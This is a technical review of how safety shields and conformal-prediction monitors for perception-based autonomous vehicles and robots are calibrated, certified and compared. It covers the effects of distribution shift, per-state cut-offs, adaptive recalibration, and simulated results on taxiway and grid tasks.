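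This analysis checks a fixed controller before deployment and doesn't restrict its actions. The calibration runs must come from that same controller, and Waite and colleagues leave the use of data from other controllers to future work. In a later paper, Geng and colleagues divided the state space along two dimensions and allowed different miss rates for different regions. They also merged similar branches to save time. On a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser distance sensor, their method again gave smaller reachable sets than the time-based method.

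## Does conformal coverage still hold once the shield is steering the agent?

Waite, Geng and colleagues calibrated their error margins on runs of the same controller they later analysed. Doing the same for a conformal shield is harder because the shield overrides the controller, which changes the runs. Engineers set the shield's cut-off using images collected earlier, without the shield, and the coverage guarantee holds only for images like those.

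### A different mix of images

Scarbro and colleagues hoped for a local guarantee, which would limit the risk of each allowed action. They point out that this would be easy to prove if the calibration images came from the shielded agent, under the most dangerous controller the shield permits. But the shield can't run without a cut-off, and the cut-off needs calibration images. In their theory, the first images therefore come from an unshielded agent that picks its actions at random. Engineers would build a shield from these, run it in simulation to collect new images, recalibrate and repeat. Scarbro and colleagues left this procedure to future work.

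In the taxiway experiment, the team collected images by placing the robot at random positions rather than by running an agent. The coverage settings of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995 therefore need not hold along a shielded run, where the robot may visit the states in different proportions. This doesn't undermine the calculated failure probabilities, because the team counted the prediction sets separately for each true state, and those frequencies don't depend on how often the robot visits each state.

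A shield can raise or lower coverage. Coverage may rise if the shield keeps the robot near the centreline, where images are easier to classify. If the robot waits and takes another picture whenever the shield's menu of allowed actions is empty, coverage may fall because the robot spends longer in places where its images are ambiguous.

### Right on average, wrong at the edge

Suppose the three-position robot's calibration images come from a controller that keeps it at the centre 90% of the time. A single cut-off gives 95% coverage overall, but the network is much less reliable at the edges:

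| True position | Share of images | Coverage | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5% | 59% | 41% |
| C | 90% | 99% | 18% |
| R | 5% | 59% | 41% |

The average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, so the calibration is correct, but at either edge the prediction set omits the true position 41% of the time.

These misses are also the ones that can endanger the robot. At the centre every action is safe, so an incorrect set can leave the robot stuck but can't endanger it. At the right edge, any non-empty set that omits R permits at least one action that takes the robot off the taxiway. With the calibration mix, the shield permits a forbidden action for 4.1% of images. If a new controller spends equal time in each position, overall coverage drops to 72% and the shield permits a forbidden action for 27% of images, although neither the network nor the cut-off has changed.

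The coverage figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. TaxiNet's distance estimates were much less accurate at the far left and far right than on the centreline, and its test data contained ten times as many centreline images as far-left ones.

### One reading and thirty steps

Even with perfect calibration, the coverage guarantee applies to each reading separately. With α = 0.005, the probability that at least one prediction set in a 30-step run omits the true state is at most 30 × 0.005 = 15% by the union bound, and would be 14% if misses were independent. With α = 0.05, the union bound exceeds 1, and independent misses would affect 79% of runs.

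The taxiing robot's figures are worse, because Scarbro and colleagues applied each coverage setting to distance and heading separately. At their strictest setting, the joint miss rate can reach 1% per image, which gives a union bound of 30% over 30 steps, though not every miss causes a failure.

To keep the chance of any miss in 30 steps below 5%, the designer needs an α of about 0.0017 per reading. That requires at least 599 calibration images, and with exactly 599 the cut-off is the highest score among them. The calculation assumes that coverage holds at every step. If the robot always starts at the centre, the distribution of its positions at step 1 differs from the distribution at step 30, so a single calibration set can't match both.

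### A cut-off for each position

The most direct fix is to calibrate separately for each true state. Scarbro and Mangal use the same principle when they model perception with per-state emission probabilities, which do not change when the shield alters how often the agent visits each state.

For the three-position robot, engineers group the calibration images by true position and compute a cut-off from each group. A new image's prediction set includes L if L's score is no higher than the cut-off for L, and likewise for C and R. With 100 images per position and α = 0.05, each cut-off is the 96th smallest score in its group. Coverage is at least 95% at each position, including the right edge, however often the robot goes there.

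The method assumes that new images from a position resemble the calibration images from that position. Its coverage therefore holds under control-based shift but not under deployment shift. It also has the same weakness as the interval table when a state covers a wide range of real positions.

Its drawback is that more runs get stuck. If the network often gives R a low probability when the robot is at the right edge, the cut-off for R has to be high. Suppose it rises from 0.93 to 0.98, so that a probability of 0.02 is enough to include R. The blurred image from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03, now produces {L, C, R} instead of {L, C}. The robot could previously steer right, but now it has no allowed action.

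It also needs data from every state. The taxiway experiment had about 55 calibration images per state, which would be enough for 95% coverage in each state. Coverage of 99% would take at least 99 images per state.

The 95% is still an average over calibration samples, and the sample also affects where the shield sends the robot. An unlucky sample could set the cut-off for R too low and also lead the robot to R more often. Engineers can prevent this by requiring every position's true miss rate to be at most α with high confidence, much as Clopper–Pearson intervals bound emission probabilities. With 100 images per position, 95% confidence in all three requires setting each cut-off at the largest score instead of the 96th smallest.

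With cut-offs chosen this way, a guarantee for a whole run follows if each image depends only on the current state. At each step inside the safe set C, the prediction set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α. The allowed actions are then safe ones, and the agent stays in C with probability at least γ. So as long as the menu is never empty, the agent stays in C for H steps with probability at least

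((1 − α)γ)^H

This resembles the interval shield's bound, with 1 − α in place of β. It also avoids the gap in that proof, because the coverage holds for each true state and not just for an average over a belief. But guaranteeing 95% over 30 steps with γ = 1 and 15 states would take about 3,300 calibration images per state, or 50,000 in all, and the resulting sets could be so large that the robot hardly moves.

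### Shifts that engineers can measure

If engineers know how the mix of states will change, they can keep a single cut-off and weight the calibration images. The weight of an image from state s is

share of time in s during deployment ÷ share of s in the calibration data

and the cut-off becomes a weighted quantile of the scores. In the example with 90% centre images, a move to equal time in each position gives a centre image a weight of 0.37 and an edge image a weight of 6.7. Each edge image then counts 18 times as much as a centre image.

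This weighting restores the average coverage for the new mix, but the misses may still concentrate at one edge. It also makes 300 images only about as informative as 66 unweighted ones. The bigger obstacle for a shield is that the weights depend on where the shielded robot spends its time, which depends on the cut-off that engineers are trying to compute.

Weighting by state can't correct for new weather or different traffic. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) generate new calibration data for such changes. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, describes the change. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns how prediction errors vary with this quantity. During operation, the system measures the quantity, uses the model to generate errors for that value and calculates a cut-off from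 them. It then adds a safety margin to account for the remaining difference between generated and real errors.

The score for a run is its largest prediction error across all steps, look-ahead times and other road users, with each error first divided by a typical value. A single cut-off therefore covers the whole run, and misses do not accumulate from step to step.

They tested this on a simulated two-lane corridor where a car had to avoid two moving obstacles. The obstacles' sideways speed indicated which of ten changed environments the car was in, and the diffusion model had trained on five of them. With the safety margin, the method met its 90% coverage target in all ten environments and had almost no collisions. When the car planned its route only once, at the start, using a fixed calibration set led to frequent collisions, and using generated data without the margin led to some. Replanning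 at every step prevented many of these collisions even where coverage had fallen, because the car could correct its route as the obstacles moved.

The margin requires a bound on how much the generated errors differ from the real ones. Engineers can estimate it from a small amount of data from the new environment, or interpolate from similar environments, which weakens the guarantee. With 500 to 1,000 generated samples, each planning step took less than half a second, compared with 42 milliseconds for planning alone. Rahaman and colleagues leave changes caused by the car's own behaviour to future work, so their method handles deployment shift but not a shield's effect on its agent.

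### Adjusting α during the run

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, needs no model of the shift. It changes the working miss rate α_t after each step according to whether the last prediction set was right:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η × (α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the set omitted the true value and 0 otherwise, and η is a learning rate. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0475, which makes the next sets larger. Each correct set raises α_t by 0.0025. These changes cancel out at one miss in 20 steps, which is the target rate.

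If α_t reaches zero, the set includes every state, so a miss is impossible until α_t rises above zero again. This limits the total number of misses for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not. With these settings and a starting value of 0.05, there can be at most three misses in 30 steps and 51 in 1,000.

That long-run guarantee doesn't protect any particular step. All three misses could happen at the taxiway's edge, where one miss is enough to cause a failure. The correction can also be disruptive. If the three-position robot's first two sets are both wrong, the next 19 sets contain all three positions and the robot has no allowed action.

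The update also requires the true value soon after each prediction. A taxiing robot that misreads its position generally doesn't find out afterwards, so it can't calculate miss_t. Existing applications avoid this problem by predicting something the agent can check later.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot is uncertain of its own position but observes every pedestrian's current position exactly. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will go, and one step later the robot can measure the error.

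In their example, the robot must stay at least 2 units away from a pedestrian. The largest of the last 30 one-step prediction errors was 0.736, so the shield requires a distance of 2.736 from the predicted position. For predictions two steps ahead, the error margin is 1.329. The shield then works like Carr and colleagues' support shield, but only over a limited number of steps. It allows an action only if, for every state the robot might be in, the robot keeps the required distance and still has a safe way to continue. The system builds this shield as it runs and uses it to discard unsafe actions while searching for a plan.

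The target is that the robot keeps its distance with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over time, where δ is the permitted failure rate. Sheng and colleagues report that the method met its safety targets in tests with recorded pedestrian movements and up to hundreds of pedestrians. The learning rate in their example is 0.0008, so a single miss lowers the working miss rate by less than 0.001. The error margin can therefore react slowly to a sudden change in how people move, unless a large new error enters the last 30 errors.

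### Switching to a backup controller

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use the same update to decide when a backup controller should take over. In their method, ACoFi, a neural network uses camera images to estimate how safe an action is. After each step, the system compares this estimate with one based on the new image. It derives a margin from the cases where the first estimate was too optimistic. The task controller stays in control only if its next action scores above a threshold plus this margin.

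The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps for a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value is below zero.

| Controller | Unsafe steps | Steps under backup | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task controller alone | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

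With α = 0.1, the adaptive margin led to a seventh as many unsafe steps as a fixed threshold, while the backup controller was active only slightly more often. The unfiltered car reached at least five times as many goals as the car with either filter.

The same network that controls the switching also determines which steps count as unsafe, so the table doesn't count collisions. If the network wrongly rates a dangerous position as safe, ACoFi does not react and the step counts as safe.

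In a second test, a simpler car had to avoid two obstacles, and α was 0.2, which permits violations on a fifth of all steps in the long run. The unfiltered car had violations on only about 3% of steps, and ACoFi reduced this to between 0% and 0.4%. The guarantee alone would therefore have allowed far more violations than occurred without a filter. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft safety guarantee. It also doesn't certify the backup controller, which is only the safest one the learned network can provide.

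### Recalibrating after each change of controller

Pedestrians react to cars, so changing a car's controller changes the pedestrian behaviour that the controller has to predict. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), which presents an early method for planning with conformal prediction, assumes this doesn't happen. The paper argues that the assumption holds approximately if the car drives cautiously enough not to affect how pedestrians move.

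Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, drop this assumption and change the controller in stages. At each stage, they run the current controller many times, measure how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths and compute a conformal error radius. Before they switch to the next controller, they enlarge the radius:

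new radius ≥ measured radius + sensitivity × change in the car's commands

The sensitivity is an upper limit on how far a change in the car's commands can move a pedestrian's path. There is a circularity here, because the new commands depend on the new radius. The method resolves it by searching for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality, or with a formula. If the measured radius q is smaller than the current radius ρ, the formula is

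new radius = (q + κρ) ÷ (1 + κ)

where κ limits how strongly a change in the radius feeds back, through the car's commands, into other agents' paths. In a test with drones, the radius started at 8 metres, the first measurement gave about 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) ÷ 1.6 = 3.82 metres, a cautious step towards the measured value. By the fifth update it was about 1 metre.

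With a chosen confidence over the collected data, an entire run under the next controller is safe with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires a valid limit on the sensitivity, a first controller that is already safe, and a feasible plan at every stage. The proof that the radius settles also requires κ to be below one third, so it doesn't cover the drone test, although the radius did settle there.

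In a test with one car and one pedestrian, the method met its 90% coverage target at every stage, and the radius settled near 0.78. When the radius was recalibrated without the extra margin, coverage fell to almost zero in the early stages before recovering. This was probably because the first car was very cautious and stayed far from the pedestrian, who hardly reacted to it. The prediction errors were therefore small, which led to a small radius. The next car drove much closer, and the pedestrian moved away from it more than the radius allowed. When the radius was calibrated only once, coverage collapsed and did not recover.

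Scarbro and colleagues' procedure for their shield also recalibrates repeatedly without an extra margin, so this result suggests it may have the same problem. But a pedestrian may respond to the controller, whereas a perception network's error rates for a given state do not, so per-state calibration can work for misclassified readings. The enlarged radius is also difficult to transfer to a discrete shield. It relies on small changes in the radius causing small changes in the commands, but a slightly higher cut-off can add one state to a prediction set and leave the shield with no allowed actions.

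The drone test provides little evidence for the extra margin, because all the compared methods avoided every collision. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, and they hardly changed their behaviour when the controller changed.

### Certifying whole runs

Engineers can avoid the problem of coverage at each step by testing the finished system. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, first use conformal prediction to decide when a backup controller should take over. They acknowledge that this stage may violate exchangeability, because the calibration data come from a system with a different switching rule. They then fix the complete system, run it N times from random starting states and count the k runs that fail. A new run is safe with probability at least

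(N − k) ÷ (N + 1)

averaged over possible sets of test runs. For a particular set, the uncertainty in the true probability of safety follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. If 2 of 50 runs fail, the formula gives 94%, and engineers can be 95% confident that the true probability is at least 88%.

The step-by-step errors no longer matter, because the test counts every failed run, whatever caused the failure. The result holds only if the starting states and the environment resemble those in the test. It also applies only to the system tested, so engineers need new runs if they change α, the shield or the controller.

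Tabbara and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car overtaking on a road with oncoming traffic. The original controller collided or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. Five separately trained safety filters, each used alone, reduced this to between 2% and 22%, and a combination of all five reduced it to 4%. Lowering α should have made the filters safer, but failures did not fall steadily. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that this was because there were few trials and because the more cautious settings made the backup controller take over far from the other cars, where it was less reliable because such situations were rare in its training.

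Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, applies whole-run testing to a filter that tracks a belief. A car approaches a person crossing the road and doesn't know where the person is heading, or whether they are walking or riding a Segway. The car updates its belief from the person's movements and ignores any possibility whose probability falls below a threshold. The filter then needs to guard only against movements that fit the remaining possibilities.

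In 20,000 simulated runs, 438 failed, which certified a safety probability of at least 97.34% with 99.999% confidence. In 475 of the runs, the car at some point ruled out a movement that the person then made. Of these, 338 failed, accounting for about three quarters of all failures. The failure rate among the other runs was only 0.5%.

Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the inference would stay reliable. The car uses the filter only if the classifier accepts the start, and otherwise hands control to the driver or to a more cautious filter. Of 20,000 runs from accepted starts, 107 failed, so the certified probability rose to 99.21%. The classifier rejected just under 5% of starts. Reaching the same safety level without it required a stricter safety threshold, which rejected many more starts.

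The certificate holds for one simulated opponent, which had learned to mislead the car by keeping the car's belief uncertain. Based on experience, Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures, but the proof does not cover this. The analysis also assumes that the filter does not change the distribution of interactions, which may not hold if people react to the car.

### Which repairs have reached discrete shields?

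None of these experiments tested a repair in a setting that combines a table of allowed actions with misclassified readings. Sheng and colleagues used a discrete shield, but their conformal margins cover pedestrians' future movements, and the robot reads their current positions without error. Hu's car can misidentify a hidden type, which is closer to misperception, but its filter is a neural network acting on continuous states. ACoFi and the filters of Tabbara and colleagues also rely on learned safety values. Rahaman and colleagues worked with continuous paths, as did Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues.

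For the taxiing robot, whole-run certification would be the easiest to add. Scarbro and colleagues calculate the failure probability of the complete shielded system from estimated frequencies, but without a confidence bound. Running the shielded robot in the simulator would provide that bound. If 59 runs from random starts all succeeded, engineers could be 95% confident that at least 95% of such runs would succeed. They would first have to decide whether a run counts as a success if the robot gets stuck. If it counts as a failure, a shield that leaves the robot stuck in 30% of runs can't have a success rate above 70%, however rarely the robot leaves the taxiway.

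## Which shield prevents most failures in tests, and at what cost?

Which shield looks best also depends on how stuck runs are counted. A shield that blocked every action from the start would never let the agent fail. Two of the shields that Scarbro and Mangal tested on TaxiNet came close to this, with the lowest failure rates and no completed runs. Any comparison therefore needs to include at least how often the agent fails and how often it gets stuck.

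### Four tasks and five shields

Scarbro and Mangal used four simulated tasks.

| Task | Aim | States | Readings | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Stay on the taxiway | 16 | 16, often wrong | 20 |
| Obstacle | Avoid obstacles on a grid | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart | 82 | 82, mostly right | 15 |
| Refuel | Avoid collisions and an empty tank | 344 | Hide the variables that signal danger | 30 |

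Earlier sections described four of the five shields: the Envelope shield, its sampling variant Fwd-Sampling, the Single-Belief shield and the support shield of Carr and colleagues. The fifth, Observation, computes a belief from the latest reading alone and then applies the threshold β as the Single-Belief shield does.

For each task, the team trained one controller with a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The reward penalised failure and favoured surviving each step and finishing the run. When the shield blocked an action, the system substituted a random allowed one. The team tested every shield with a threshold at nine values of β between 0.50 and 0.95, with 200 runs per setting. A run counted as safe only if the agent completed all its steps without failing or getting stuck. The error rates were again either random or adversarial within the intervals.

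### The lowest failure rates

The next table shows each shield at the threshold where it failed least, under random error rates. The support shield has no threshold.

| Shield | TaxiNet: fail | TaxiNet: stuck | TaxiNet: safe | Obstacle: fail | Obstacle: stuck | Obstacle: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Support | 9% | 91% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
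| Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| Fwd-Sampling | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% | 8.5% | 86% | 5.5% |
| Single-Belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |

Among the shields that completed any runs, the Envelope shield failed least on both tasks. Under adversarial rates on TaxiNet it failed in 27% of runs and the Single-Belief shield in 37.5%. (The paper's appendix is not entirely consistent. For the Envelope shield on Obstacle, its text gives 3% failures and 85% stuck, while its data table has 5.5% and 80.5%.)

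The ten-point lead on TaxiNet probably overstates the difference. Each figure is the lowest of nine noisy results, and picking the lowest favours results that were low by chance. The Envelope shield's 25.5% comes from β = 0.90. At β = 0.95, where it should be stricter, it failed in 34% of runs, only slightly less than the Single-Belief shield's 35.5%. Averaged over both thresholds and both kinds of error rate, the Envelope shield failed in 30% of runs and the Single-Belief shield in 37%. With 800 runs per shield, a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance.

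The ranking changes when the aim is to complete as many runs as possible. These are the best settings for that purpose, again under random rates:

| Shield | TaxiNet: fail | TaxiNet: stuck | TaxiNet: safe | Obstacle: fail | Obstacle: stuck | Obstacle: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Belief | 36% | 1% | 63% | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| Fwd-Sampling | 39% | 1% | 60% | 21.5% | 46% | 32.5% |
| Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 31% |
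| Observation | 64% | 0% | 36% | 12.5% | 78% | 9.5% |

On TaxiNet, lowering the Single-Belief shield's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 nearly eliminated stuck runs and raised the failure rate by only half a percentage point. A designer tuning only for a low failure rate would have picked 0.95, and the agent would have completed 14 percentage points fewer runs.

### How much one reading reveals

Scarbro and Mangal explain most of these differences by how far a single reading narrows down the state.

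On CartPole, one reading nearly identifies the state, so remembering earlier readings or tracking a set of beliefs adds little. Under random rates, the Observation, Single-Belief and support shields each failed in 1.5% of runs, Fwd-Sampling failed in 0.5%, and none of the four got stuck. The Envelope shield was too slow for the full set of CartPole tests, but it could have lowered the failure rate by at most a percentage point or so.

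Obstacle is much harder because its 50 states share three readings. At least 17 states have the same most likely reading, and an action that is safe in some of them is dangerous in others. If a reading fits ten cells equally well and moving north is safe in eight, the Observation shield scores that move 0.8 and blocks it at β = 0.90. A shield with memory scores the same move 1 if the agent's earlier moves and readings rule out the two dangerous cells. This is why the Observation shield froze on Obstacle, while the Single-Belief shield still completed nearly a third of its runs at its most cautious setting.

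TaxiNet has as many readings as states, but the network misreads so often that several positions remain plausible after each picture. Scarbro and Mangal suspect that most of the Envelope shield's remaining failures come from information missing from the camera images rather than from the looseness of the envelope. Their explanation is plausible because a loose envelope can explain stuck runs more easily than failures.

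The Refuel results fit this account less well. Readings in Refuel hide the variables that show whether a collision or an empty tank is close, so an agent should need its history. With β = 0.90, the Single-Belief shield had no failures in 200 runs but got stuck in 84% of them. Yet the memoryless Observation shield, at the lowest threshold of 0.50, completed 97% of runs, failed in 3% and never got stuck. At the same threshold, the Single-Belief shield failed in 0.5% and got stuck in 37.5%.

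The Observation shield probably blocked very little, because after an uninformative reading its belief covers many states, and most actions are safe in at least half of them. If so, the 97% mainly reflects a controller that had already learned to avoid danger. Only a run without any shield could confirm this.

### Does the envelope stop the right runs?

Ending runs early lowers the failure rate even if the runs are chosen arbitrarily. A fair test of the Envelope shield is therefore to compare it with a simple baseline that uses the Single-Belief shield and refuses to start a certain share of runs, picked at random. Random refusals reduce failures and completions in the same proportion, so the number of failures per completed run stays the same. A shield that mostly stops dangerous runs should lower this ratio.

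The table gives the lowest ratio that each shield reached at any of the settings in the paper's main results.

| Task and error rates | Envelope | Single-Belief |
|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, random | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| TaxiNet, adversarial | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Obstacle, random | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Obstacle, adversarial | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The Envelope shield does better under random rates. Under adversarial rates, it loses that advantage on TaxiNet and does worse than the Single-Belief shield on Obstacle. There, the Single-Belief shield at β = 0.95 completed 31.5% of runs and failed in 12%, while the Envelope shield at β = 0.80 completed 32% and failed in 19%. Some of the ratios of failures to completed runs are based on few events, such as the 0.39, which comes from 11 failures and 28 completed runs, so neither shield has a clear lead.

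An additional TaxiNet experiment points the same way. Scarbro and Mangal varied the significance level of the Clopper–Pearson intervals from 0.01 to 0.30, which makes the intervals wider or narrower, and tried thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The threshold mattered far more than the interval width. At β = 0.9 under adversarial rates, the best results were:

| Shield | Fail | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
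| Envelope | 27% | 19.5% | 53.5% |
| Fwd-Sampling | 28.5% | 16.5% | 55% |
| Single-Belief | 29.5% | 0.5% | 70% |

Here the Envelope shield lowered the failure rate by 2.5 percentage points but raised the rate of stuck runs by 19 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Envelope shield, because the optimiser chose the error rates to harm it and the team reused those rates for the other shields. Still, a designer would have to consider a failure nearly eight times as bad as a stuck run for that trade to be worthwhile.

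At the same threshold, the Envelope shield usually fails less often than the Single-Belief shield, but much of that safety comes from stopping more often. Beyond these averages, it adds a proven but weak lower bound.

### Conformal sets against intervals

In a separate experiment, Scarbro and Mangal compared their belief-based shields with the conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues, which allows an action only if it is safe in every state of the prediction set. To make the comparison fair, they used data from the same network, the one from the simulated taxiway, for both kinds of shield. Each simulated reading supplied a best estimate for the belief-based shields and a prediction set for the conformal one. Runs again lasted 20 steps.

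| Shield | Setting | Fail | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | Coverage 0.95 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Conformal | Coverage 0.995 | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Envelope | β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Fwd-Sampling | β = 0.80 | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Single-Belief | β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The conformal shield had the lowest failure rate in the table at coverage 0.995, where it failed less than half as often as the Envelope shield but completed only one run in fifty. At coverage 0.95 it never got stuck, but it failed in three runs out of four, the highest rate in the table. The results were similar in the adversarial runs, where the conformal shield at coverage 0.995 failed in 15.5% of runs and got stuck in 84%, compared with 39% and 41% for the Envelope shield.

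Among the shields, the conformal shield has the most failures per completed run, with 3.0 at the lower coverage and 6.3 at the higher one. The Single-Belief shield has 1.2 and the Envelope shield 1.5. Scarbro and Mangal attribute the conformal shield's high stuck rates to the fact that it ignores history and the states' probabilities.

The 75% failure rate is less surprising than it looks because a constant risk of 6.7% per step would produce it over 20 steps, and the joint miss rate at this setting can reach 10%.

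The test may also have put the conformal shield at a disadvantage. The shield's coverage was correct for the network's measured error rates, but the simulator drew new rates from the 95% intervals around those rates. Each state had only about 55 test images, so even a misreading that never occurred has an interval from 0 to 6.5%, and a rate from the middle of that range is 3.2%. With more than a dozen possible misreadings per state, these increases can make the simulated network much less accurate than the one Scarbro and colleagues calibrated. The belief-based shields face the same extra errors, but the Envelope shield's intervals allow for them and a fixed conformal cut-off doesn't.

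Some of the printed error bars also don't match the stated number of runs. Scarbro and Mangal report 200 runs for every configuration, but the 95% interval for the Envelope shield's 32% is 23% to 42%, which fits 100 runs. With 200 runs it would be about 26% to 39%. The intervals for the other belief-based shields also fit 100 runs, as do their percentages, which are all whole numbers. The conformal shield's error bars match 200 runs. The large differences in the table hold with either number of runs, but the gap between 22% and 26% completed runs means little.

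Both belief-based approaches did worse here than in the main TaxiNet experiment, where the Envelope shield failed in 25.5% of runs. Part of the reason may be that the team reused the controller from the main experiment, although the network now made different errors. The experiment also assumes that nothing shifts between calibration and use, so its results can't show which approach works better when the shield changes where the agent goes.

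### Time per decision

The Envelope shield solves dozens of linear programs after each reading, which makes it thousands of times slower than the Single-Belief shield. The table gives average times on a server with a 48-core processor. They include updating the belief and checking the actions, but not running the controller or the perception network.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
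|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.9 µs | microseconds | 3.2 µs | not feasible |
| Observation | 1.6 µs | microseconds | 2.0 µs | about 0.1 ms |
| Single-Belief | 9.4 µs | 31.6 µs | 32.0 µs | about 0.2 ms |
| Fwd-Sampling | 21.2 ms | 67.0 ms | 7.1 ms | 383.9 ms |
| Envelope | 83.1 ms | 643.1 ms | not practical | not feasible |

The Envelope shield takes 83.1 milliseconds per decision on TaxiNet, or about 12 decisions per second. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second would move 0.8 metres during each decision. On Obstacle, the shield makes about three decisions every two seconds. These are averages, and a real vehicle also needs a limit on the slowest decision. A small onboard computer would probably take longer than the server did.

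Going from 16 to 50 states roughly triples both the number of linear programs and the number of unknowns in each, and the measured time rose almost eightfold. If the time kept growing at that rate, the Envelope shield would need about 20 seconds per decision on Refuel, which has 344 states. This estimate is unreliable because it rests on only two measurements and the number of states isn't the only factor. Fwd-Sampling, for example, was faster on CartPole than on TaxiNet. Still, the Envelope shield would have to become far faster before it could handle a problem of Refuel's size.

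Scarbro and Mangal suggest Fwd-Sampling as a substitute for the Envelope shield on larger models, and on TaxiNet it performed nearly as well in a quarter of the time. On Refuel, however, it got stuck in every run at its lowest-failure setting and finished only 18.5% of runs at its best setting for completions, compared with 62% for the Single-Belief shield. Single-Belief also needs less computation, and Scarbro and Mangal call it the strongest lightweight default in these tests.

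### The missing control

The paper's result tables have no row for the controller without a shield, so they show which shields did better than others but not how many failures any shield prevented. On CartPole and on the loosest setting of Refuel, the controller alone may well have performed about the same.

A shield could even increase failures. On TaxiNet, the Observation shield at β = 0.85 never got stuck but failed in 64% of runs, and the unshielded controller may well have failed less often. The controller used its recent history to choose actions, whereas the shield judged each proposed action by a single reading and sometimes replaced it with a random alternative.

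Random replacement affects the other results too. It is simple and treats all shields alike, but few engineers would use it when the shield has already calculated a score for each action. Substituting the highest-scoring action would probably reduce failures, especially for permissive shields, which allow riskier actions, so the published ranking might change.

Each task had only one controller, so the error bars reflect only random variation between simulated runs. Reinforcement learning can produce different controllers from different random starts, and some may suit a particular shield better than others. Repeating the experiment with, say, ten controllers per task would show how much the results depend on the controller.

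The simulator also gives every method favourable conditions. It has the same finite states and transition probabilities as the shield's model, and its error rates stay inside the intervals. It leaves out lasting glare, new weather and coarse state boundaries. The results are therefore better evidence of how the shields compare under their own assumptions than of how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway.

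All the direct evidence comes from closely connected researchers, since Scarbro and Mangal also worked on the conformal shield. No independent group appears to have published a replication. The code, models and experiment scripts are public, so another group should be able to add an unshielded controller or a better replacement rule quickly.

### Tests on robots and aircraft

The interval shields and the conformal shield have run only in simulation, but related methods have been tested on hardware. In *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), a four-legged robot had to cross an 8-by-8-metre room without touching the chairs. A neural network drew a box around each chair it detected, and the system enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres before planning a path. This margin came from conformal calibration in simulation and carried a guaranteed safety rate of 85% in new environments. The researchers ran 60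 trials in 30 room arrangements, divided between this method and a less cautious baseline, and report that the guarantee held on the real robot.

That is encouraging for conformal calibration, because the margin carried over from simulated to real images, but the test was small. A method with a true safety rate of only 75% would reach 85% or better in 30 trials about one time in ten. The task also differed from taxiing, because this robot could keep further away from everything it saw, which a robot that may be at either edge of a taxiway cannot do. The drone flights of Tan and colleagues are even less comparable to taxiing, because they tested resistance to sensor attacks, not to misclassification.

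Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has demonstrated automated taxiing outside the simulator, using an experimental machine-learning system on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. The project, with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, is meant to establish what regulators should require of safety-related AI. Pilots remained closely involved in the work at Ames. Boeing (2025) describes one set of tests in which engineers sent digital taxi instructions to the aircraft, and the crew confirmed them and carried them out by hand. Neither account describes a test of an interval or conformal shield.

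The closest equivalent to a shield in flight is runtime assurance, the aviation term for a monitor that can transfer control from an untrusted component to a trusted backup. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites Darren Cofer and colleagues' flight test of a collision-avoidance neural network protected in this way, and their earlier work on learning-based taxiing. Such a flight can show whether a monitor and its backup work together on a real aircraft. Testing whether a belief envelope or a prediction set catches the misreadings that matter would require a different experiment, with labelled positions and deliberately difficult light.
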